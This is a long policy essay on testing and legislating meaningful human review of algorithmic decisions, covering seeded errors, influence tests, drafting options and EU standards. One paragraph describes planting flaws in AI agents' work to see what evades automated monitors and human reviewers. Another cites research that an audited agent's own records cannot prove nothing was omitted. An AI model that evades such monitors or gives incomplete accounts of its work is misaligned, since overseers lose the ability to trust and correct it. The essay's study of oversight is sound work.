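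Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. Although the reviewers were AI systems, the result suggests that a test of human reviewers should include files with important information missing. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that criticized every sentence could have scored 100. A test with planted errors therefore also needs outputs known to be correct.

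If a supervisor plants errors only in files already on a reviewer's desk, the test misses errors that never reach her. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all the work of a company's AI agents and counting how many escape both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. An employer could do the same by planting strong applications that the software has wrongly rated red and counting those the manager never opens as missed.

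Frequent seeding changes the behavior it measures. Airport screeners find fewer threats when threats are rare, and inserting images of threats is partly a remedy for this. An airport that inserts them every day benefits from the extra alertness every day, but an agency that seeded errors for one announced week each year would measure alertness that might fade soon afterward. Heavy seeding could also make officials too suspicious, so that they overturned more correct outputs.

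A seeded error must not hurt anyone. Airport tests use only images of bombs, but a benefits office that altered a real claimant's file could refuse her food assistance. The safest approach is to use invented people or closed cases, and to have the computer system block any letter or payment resulting from a test case. The office also has to add staff time for the tests, or real claimants will wait longer.

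### What a short record can prove

Suppose a reviewer has approved 300 outputs in a row, and earlier tests have shown that 5 percent of the software's outputs are wrong. About 15 of the 300 should then have been errors. If her catch rate is *c*, the chance that she would catch none of them is

*(1 − 0.05c)³⁰⁰*.

If a reviewer catches 20 percent of errors, the probability of a record like hers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. Her record is therefore evidence against a catch rate above about 20 percent. It is compatible with a lower rate, since a reviewer who catches 10 percent of errors would have a 22 percent chance of producing the same record.

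With seeded errors, the agency can learn more from fewer cases. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of errors has a (1 − *c*)⁶⁰ chance of missing all of 60 seeded errors, and this chance falls below 5 percent when *c* is about 5 percent. If she misses all 60, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that her catch rate on errors of this kind is below about 5 percent. To observe her with 60 natural errors, it would need about 1,200 cases if 5 percent of outputs were wrong, and 24,000 if one in 400 were.

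Sixty seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who catches almost nothing, but not to rank competent ones. If an official catches 18 of the 60, her catch rate is probably between 20 and 43 percent. The agency would learn even less about the false override rate of someone like Reviewer A by testing her on 60 outputs known to be right. She changes about one right output in 190, so she would probably change none of them. The agency would do better to measure her catch rate with seeded errors and her false override rate by rechecking her real overrides.

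Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". This claim is too strong when the system is accurate and the record is short. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, about two-thirds of 420-case shifts will contain no errors, and even a perfect reviewer will have nothing to override in those shifts.

### A judgment before the answer appears

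An agency can also require the reviewer to record her own judgment before she sees the system's output, as Hua and colleagues did in their face-matching experiment. The agency can then count how often she initially disagreed with the system and how often she changed her mind.

A reviewer who guesses will often disagree with the software, so disagreement alone is hard to interpret. The agency also has to know who was right. Suppose it rechecks 100 cases in which an official first disagreed with the software, and finds that the official was right in 50 and the software in the other 50. If she switched to the software's answer in 45 of the cases where it was right and five of those where it was wrong, she used its advice well. If she switched in 45 cases of each kind, she was deferring without distinguishing good advice from bad.

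Reviewers can defeat this measure by entering an arbitrary first judgment and waiting for the algorithm's answer. The agency can make that riskier by occasionally withholding the answer, so that the first judgment becomes the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests regularly giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm.

Such cases also help explain a low catch rate. An official who finds 60 percent of seeded errors when she works alone, but only 20 percent when she can see the software's answer, evidently has the skill. Another face-matching course would probably do little for her, but hiding the answer until she has decided might help a lot. If she finds 20 percent either way, the problem is her skill, her evidence or the time she has.

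### Swapping the recommendation

An influence test measures how much the machine's recommendation influences the reviewer's decision. The tester gives comparable reviewers the same files with opposite recommendations and compares their decisions.

Suppose 20 officials with similar experience each decide the same 40 closed claims. For each claim, the tester randomly chooses ten officials to see the recommendation "refuse", and the other ten see "pay". The officials refuse 80 percent of claims when they see "refuse" and 30 percent when they see "pay". Because the evidence is identical, the recommendation accounts for the difference of 50 percentage points. If no recommendation pushed an official toward the opposite decision, 30 percent of the decisions would have been refusals and 20 percent payments whatever the software recommended, while the other 50 percent depended on the recommendation.

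If all the officials were rubber-stamping, reversing the automated output would change the share who decide a given way by 100 percentage points. When Howard and colleagues gave the same pairs of faces opposite labels in an experiment, the difference was 6 to 8 points.

This test comes closer than any other measure to showing what a reviewer would have done if the machine's output had been different. Nobody can observe that directly, because an official who has already decided a claim can't approach it fresh with the opposite recommendation. The test uses her colleagues' decisions as a substitute, so its result is an average over many officials and files and can't establish what one official would have done with one claim.

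If the software is right 95 percent of the time and the file is ambiguous, a sensible official should give its recommendation some weight. The tester should therefore include files with decisive evidence, such as an address history that rules out a match. If the recommendation changes decisions on those files, officials are putting it ahead of the evidence. Finding that the recommendation has no effect on decisions doesn't prove that the officials reviewed well, because they may have ignored both the software and the file and followed their own prejudices.

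Using the same files for both recommendations separates the effect of the recommendation from the difficulty of the file. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists examined 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. In everyday use, a drop in accuracy could come from the scan as well as the suggestion, because software may make most of its mistakes on the scans that are hardest for people too.

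The method can also compare different screens or procedures. The EDPS describes another study, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations led to significantly worse choices when they came with easily understood explanations. An agency planning to add explanations to its software could run an influence test with and without them before assuming they would help.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

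Measuring catch rates requires knowing which outputs are wrong, and nobody ever knows whether a refused loan was. Fairness is also a problem, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), because it has several definitions and a system can't satisfy them all at once.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by planting errors in the facts instead of the decision. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulently high. A bank could put another customer's statement into a loan file. Whatever an officer thinks of the applicant, she ought to notice that the statement isn't his. This test shows whether she checks the facts, but not whether she judges them well.

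To test reviewers' judgment, an agency could ask several experienced officials to decide each test case independently and keep only the cases on which they agree. The catch rate would then measure agreement with those officials, who may share prejudices. It would also exclude the difficult cases, where review is perhaps most valuable.

An influence test only compares decisions on identical files, so it can be used without knowing the right answers. This makes it especially useful for loans, leases and hiring. It can show whether the reviewer or the machine determined the decisions, which is close to the standard in European law. It can't show whether the decisions were good.

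### Checklists and experiments

Most of these measures take effort, and an auditor could use a checklist instead. Langer and colleagues compare the two approaches for the EU AI Act. Their example checklist items are whether somebody has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI outputs too much, whether she has received adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues take the checklist approach. They worked with a bank's software developers and compliance staff to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a list of questions for people who build recruitment software.

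The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and test whether they detect faulty outputs and correct them accurately. Langer and colleagues find that checklists are efficient but may lead an auditor to assume that oversight works. Experiments can show whether oversight works, but they need specialists to design and interpret them, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by adding an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result.

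This trigger is too narrow, because a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong. The official with 420 matches had the training and the authority, so she would pass most checklists, but an hour of seeded errors would show that she was rubber-stamping. A checklist is more reliable when the answer is no. If the software has no override function, nobody needs an experiment to show that reviewers can't override it.

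Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, organizations can justify almost any arrangement afterward as the best possible one. An agency can guard against this by choosing its measures and minimum scores before collecting data.

Ghanem combines the two approaches in a table of conditions for effective oversight, each with an indicator of whether an organization meets it. The table concerns software security, but most of it applies equally well to benefits or hiring. The last column below adds a way each indicator can mislead.

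| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded faults without the machine's help | She may do worse once she sees its answer |
| Time | Median review time against the time available; length of the queue | A long review may include idle time |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | She may not have read a complete record |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier judgment on record; disagreement rate | She may have entered a guess |
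| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded faults over time; override rate against the machine's error rate | Seeded faults may be easier than real ones |
| Organizational independence | Reporting lines; register of conflicts of interest | Informal pressure leaves no record |
| Authority to halt the system | Time taken to stop it in drills | Staff may know that a drill is coming |

The ICO's control measures lean toward the checklist. It expects organizations to give reviewers adequate training, a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior managers. It also expects a documented test plan with a sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and an acceptable tolerance for error. But these targets seem to concern the system's accuracy, so an organization could meet them without finding out how many errors its reviewers catch. Mystery shopping would reveal this, but the ICO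 lists it only among the "options to consider". In its draft, the Dutch authority likewise says only that organizations "may" use it. The Dutch government announced on July 31, 2025, that the authority had developed its guidelines (Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making*, 2025).

Some tests take much more time than others. Rechecking 760 of Reviewer A's decisions at ten minutes each would take about 127 hours, three-quarters of the 167 hours she spent reviewing all 10,000 claims at one minute each. At one minute per file, the influence test with 20 officials and 40 files would take about 13 hours in total, and a test with 60 seeded errors would take each official one hour. Someone also has to prepare the test files, but several offices that use the same software could share them, as long as the officials don't discuss the answers with each other.

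Testing can also make reviewers less willing to question the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns of this "chilling effect" and suggests that it depends on how an organization monitors its staff and explains the monitoring to them. Officials who fear punishment for each mistake may stick to the system's answer, as the Polish advisers did. They have less reason to do so if the agency reports results for the whole team and uses them to fix caseloads and screens before it blames anyone.

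## How could a law be written so that compliance can be checked?

Compliance is easier to check if a law requires things that leave evidence, such as a test result or a log of the documents a reviewer opened. The table compares five ways to draft such a law. An organization could comply with any of these versions without real review, but faking a test score takes more effort than adding a line to a job description.

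| Drafting option | Who checks | Evidence they need | Main cost | How to comply without real review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list of elements | Any auditor | Personnel files, policies, a look at the software | Low, mostly paperwork | Meet every item, then approve everything |
| Prescribed procedure | An auditor who knows the task | Worksheets, a second reviewer's result | Staff time on each case | Decide at a glance, then fill in the worksheet to match |
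| Recorded reasons for every decision | An auditor, appeal body or court | The reasons, the file and the access log | A few minutes per case | Paste in reasons or have software write them |
| Performance requirement | An independent tester | Catch rate and false override rate in ordinary conditions | Test cases with known answers | Use easy errors, or warn staff about the test |
| Presumption that nobody reviewed the case | A regulator or court | Whatever the organization can produce | Record-keeping, and penalties for honest reviews that left no trace | Assemble a convincing file |

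### A longer list

A legislature could add elements to Colorado's list, such as a maximum shift length, which an auditor could check against the staff schedule. But Langer and colleagues point out that one can always add another requirement to such a list or specify an existing one in more detail. An official who meets every requirement can still approve 420 matches in a shift.

Some requirements that are easy to check may not improve reviews. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, found that policies calling for "meaningful" involvement tend to require reviewers who can overrule the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Many officials can already overrule their software, but Green argues that their overrides usually make decisions worse. He also cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm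 more even when it was wrong. An auditor could quickly confirm that software has an explanation screen, but the screen might make the reviews worse.

### The forensic procedure

The Georgetown researcher Jameson Spivack told Quartz he would suggest more specific forensic guidelines. They would draw on standards from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, a body of forensic specialists, for comparing images and training the people who compare them.

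Forensic examiners often compare faces in four steps. They analyze each photograph separately, compare the features, evaluate the similarities and differences, and have a second examiner verify the conclusion. The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), proposed by the American forensic standards body OSAC, covers this kind of manual work. According to a summary by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, the guide rules out identifying people from facial measurements taken on photographs and recommends laying one image over another only as part of a feature-by-feature comparison. An auditor with forensic training could check an examiner's worksheet against instructions like these.

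A statute could not simply cite ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, however, because the guide sets no operating procedure and no training, documentation or reporting requirements, and does not address facial recognition algorithms. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists a separate proposal on the minimum documentation for a comparison and a 2026 item on training reviewers "to competency". The Policing Project has also urged Congress to develop national training standards for reviewers. Legislators would have to combine several documents or, as Spivack suggested, have someone write guidelines based on them. A competency standard would be more useful than a requirement to attend a course if reviewers had to pass a test.

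Biometric Update's *Danish forensic procedure addresses subjectivity in face biometrics investigations* describes full face comparisons that take half a day each and end in a score from −3 to +3. At that pace, the benefits office in the earlier example would need 1,050 working days to review its 2,100 matches, compared with five days at one minute per match. The office could reserve the full procedure for matches that a check of the address history did not rule out.

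An official could still reach a conclusion first and then fill in the feature checklist to match. The Danish procedure makes this harder because it is double-blind, so a verifier who does not know the first conclusion cannot copy it. But the procedure applies only to faces, so it can't be used to review a loan decision.

### Reasons for agreeing

A duty to record reasons for every decision would work for loans as well as face recognition. It would also remove the extra work that reviewers face for disagreeing when they must explain only their overrides. If each explanation took two minutes, the benefits office would spend 70 hours writing them, on top of 35 hours of review.

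Software can check whether a record includes reasons, but not whether they are true. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested an automatic format check on 164 altered versions of three invented decision records, each version with one defect. The check rejected every version that lacked a required field and none of the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim and the rule applied to it were blank. Brandes wrote both the format and the defects, so the result is weak evidence of how often real records are faulty. But his main point holds for any format, since a false record that is complete and consistent will pass any check that uses only the record.

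Explanations required by law can also be uninformative. Brandes examined 25 explanations that online platforms had given, as EU law requires, for restricting content. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners about keeping records for accountability. Most of those who noticed changes in their organizations welcomed the changes, but some described colleagues who falsified records.

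An auditor therefore needs the case file and the access log as well as the reasons. A statute on human review could also require reviewers to record their reasons before the refusal letter goes out. American courts apply the same principle to agencies, judging a decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted and distrusting reasons it supplies later.

As an illustration, Washington's definition could read:

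> "Meaningful human review" means that, before the agency acts on a facial recognition result, a trained person with authority to change the decision examines relevant evidence that the system did not use and records the main evidence for and against the result, whether the person accepts or rejects it.

An auditor could verify from the log that the official opened the address history before the office sent the letter. The auditor could then draw a random sample of files and compare each history with what the official wrote about it. The official who approved 420 matches after looking only at two photographs and a score for each would fail in every case.

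She could adapt by opening each history for two seconds and copying an address into the form, and the log would look fine. The auditor would catch her only by reading the files and finding, for instance, that the address she copied was in a different city from the other woman's.

### A score in the statute

A performance requirement would deal with that official more directly. Washington's definition could instead read, again as an illustration:

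> "Meaningful human review" means review of a facial recognition result, before the agency acts on it, by a team that (a) has authority to alter the decision and (b) rejected at least 70 percent of false matches and no more than 5 percent of true matches in an independent test conducted under ordinary working conditions within the past twelve months.

The percentages are placeholders. The training condition has been removed because the test would show whether officials can do the job, however they learned it. An auditor could verify who ran the test and when, whether the officials had their usual minute per match, whether the false matches resembled the software's real mistakes, and how many matches of each kind the team rejected. The tester would have to choose the dates and participants, because the office could otherwise send its best people on a quiet day.

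The legislature would also have to allow for chance when setting the pass mark. Suppose five officials each see 60 false matches, 300 in total. If the pass mark were 210, or 70 percent, a team that catches exactly 70 percent in the long run would fail nearly half the time. If the legislature wanted 95 percent confidence that a team's long-run rate was above 70 percent, the pass mark would have to be 224, or about 75 percent.

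A pass mark for reviewers does not limit how many people the office harms. If the team catches 70 percent of the office's 2,000 false matches, 600 innocent applicants still lose their food assistance, and about 86 percent of all refusals are wrong. A limit on the share of refusals that are wrong would protect applicants better. To meet it, the office would have to improve the software as well as the reviewers.

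### Presuming that nobody reviewed the case

A legal presumption determines which side loses when evidence is missing. Without one, an applicant in Washington would need the agency's own records to show that nobody had reviewed her match. If the law presumed that nobody had reviewed it, the agency would lose unless it produced records showing that someone had, much as Uber lost in Amsterdam.

The presumption does not define review, so a law would have to combine it with one of the other options. Someone must also be able to invoke it, either a regulator or a person with a right to sue, and Washington's chapter provides for neither. The presumption would treat a careful official who kept no notes as having done no review. That is harsh, but an agency can avoid it by keeping notes.

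The organization would have a strong incentive to make its file look impressive. Brandes cites research on AI agents by Zhao and colleagues, which found that a record written only by the audited party cannot prove that nothing was left out. A court should therefore give more weight to evidence that the organization could not easily create afterward, such as an outside test or an access log held by the vendor.

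Legislators can also reduce the incentive to falsely claim human review. In California, a business is exempt from the rules on automated decisions if a qualifying human takes part. Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. A company therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by claiming a review that never took place, so auditors should have fewer such claims to disprove.

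### Green's objection

Green doubts that human review deserves this central place in regulation, however well lawmakers define it. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven, including Washington's law, called for "meaningful" human input. He found the documents partly by looking into controversial tools, so his counts don't represent policy worldwide.

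He finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies rely on. And because the policies imply that someone will catch the errors, they give "a false sense of security" and make it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems.

They also shift blame down to the people who use a system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose the system.

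He proposes that agencies justify a high-stakes system before they adopt it. A written report would first have to show that the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

- If the decision requires a lot of judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone.
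- If it requires little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can mostly decide.
- In the two mixed cases, humans should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The benefits office is a mixed case. Deciding whether two photographs show the same woman takes little discretion, but most of the matches are wrong.

If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also show before adoption that they can do so. Green suggests testing members of the public first, since online experiments are quick and cheap, and then practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would also need a plan to monitor its staff after adoption.

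The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The version of Washington's bill that the state House passed in 2020 had a similar approval step but did not require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

### How far the objection goes

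Imperfect review may be better than none. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong much less often when a human had reviewed them, and if the cases were comparable, removing the review would have hurt many people. Green agrees that governments should not simply remove the human reviewers, but in many cases he would remove the algorithm instead. The argument for imperfect review therefore matters most where a legislature has already decided to allow the system. A weak review clause is worth having there, as long as nobody uses it to justify allowing the system.

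Another reply is that when an agency fails to prove its case, the decision goes back to officials working alone, who have not had to prove that they decide well. Sargeant and colleagues consider software that withholds its least certain predictions and leaves those cases to people. They call the assumption that unaided judgment is better in such cases "frequently unwarranted". Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately than public servants.

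Green would require an agency to show both that the algorithm improves decisions and that people can oversee it, but an algorithm can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 5 percent of claims, and officials using software wrongly refuse 3 percent but catch almost none of the software's errors. Green's test would bar the software, although applicants would be better off with it. Requiring the agency to compare the two arrangements on the same cases would be fairer, provided the agency did not then advertise its reviewers as a safeguard.

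The proof may also be impossible to obtain. A lender cannot establish the true catch rate for its refusals because it does not know which ones were wrong. Laboratory results may not hold in the office. Green acknowledges that practitioners' responses to an algorithm depend on local details and can change over time. He therefore wants monitoring, but this variability also weakens any evidence gathered before adoption. Langer and colleagues add that small businesses may lack the resources to show compliance, and that it is unclear how often to repeat tests as software and staff change.

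Some of these difficulties are practical. The benefits office could run the software for three months without acting on its matches, investigate a sample to learn which were wrong, and test its officials on that sample. A lender could at least plant factual errors or run an influence test. The legislature would have to specify which proof suits each kind of decision.

Where no proof is available, Green's default is still reasonable for an agency that wants to cut off someone's food based on a face match, because an agency should not cite a safeguard it cannot show to work. His default is less convincing where doing without the software also hurts people, for instance because officials working alone take months to approve urgent claims.

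Green thinks effective oversight may be possible. He accepts that the child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania overrode many of their tool's errors, and describes how far oversight can improve as "an open empirical question". But he argues that better oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. Testing reviewers cannot resolve that objection, because it concerns the system's purpose.

### Restricting the use instead

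If review cannot be shown to work, a legislature can ban that use of the technology. The digital rights group EFF recommended in 2020 that lawmakers first consider bans or moratoria on at least the most egregious uses of face recognition, such as real-time tracking, and otherwise set specific technical and legal limits. A ban is easier to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the agency runs searches or has someone else run them. Under a ban, the benefits office would have to find another way to identify the 100 people who claim twice, or pay their duplicate claims.

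The legislature could instead limit how the office uses a match, by extending Washington's "sole basis" rule from police to benefits claims. The office could then refuse a claim only if evidence other than the photographs supported the refusal, and an auditor could check the file for that evidence.

A higher threshold would send fewer errors to reviewers. If it cut false matches from one in a million comparisons to one in 100 million, and the software still found 80 of the 100 real cases, the office would have 100 matches to review, 20 of them false. A half-day forensic comparison of each match would take 50 working days in total instead of 1,050. The 20 false matches would probably be close lookalikes. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that people may be unable to correct the software, because it is often more accurate than they are and errs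 on difficult cases. The office would still need the address histories.

Software could also flag its uncertain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues prefer this to hiding them, because hiding them would leave people to decide without a prediction more often for some groups than for others, which could be unlawful discrimination. But they are unsure whether flags improve decisions, so a legislature would have to test this safeguard too.

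### The European standard on human oversight

The most detailed attempt to make human oversight checkable is a technical standard for the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively", but leaves much of the detail to standards, which CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations, are drafting. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, according to CEN's listing for a related draft, *prEN 18286*. Unlike a presumption that nobody reviewed the case, this one favors the system's provider, so a regulator who thought the oversight inadequate would have to overcome it.

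On August 7, 2026, DIN published *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of prEN 18229-3, the draft standard on human oversight. The comment period in Germany ended on October 7, and the standard was apparently still a draft in late November.

The table of contents published by DIN lists awareness of automation bias and testing for it separately. Testing could be much more useful than telling people about the bias if it measures how overseers perform and the standard sets a score they must reach. Other headings cover overload, functions for overriding and reversing an output, and the review of remote biometric identification. The draft's clauses on biometric review cover technically preventing the release of unreviewed identifications, and the independence, competency and documentation of reviewers.

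The presumption would help the company that builds the system more than it would help applicants. A vendor could follow the standard, and the benefits office could still give its officials only a minute to review each match. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the Act for dividing responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and the organizations that use their systems, and they expect the duty to make people aware of that bias to be hard to enforce. The draft standard includes a section on measures for the user to carry out, so the final version could narrow this gap.

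The work is late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a small group of experts should finish six of the most delayed drafts to make the standards available by the end of 2026. They called the decision "exceptional" and said it balanced speed against inclusiveness and transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated November 27, shows that this balance is still disputed.

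While the European standards are pending, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued a guideline on human oversight. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international guidance document, was open for comment in Germany until February 2026. Following either document does not give a provider the AI Act's presumption of conformity. The first duties under Article 14 begin in December 2027, which leaves providers about a year to build to a standard that is not yet final.
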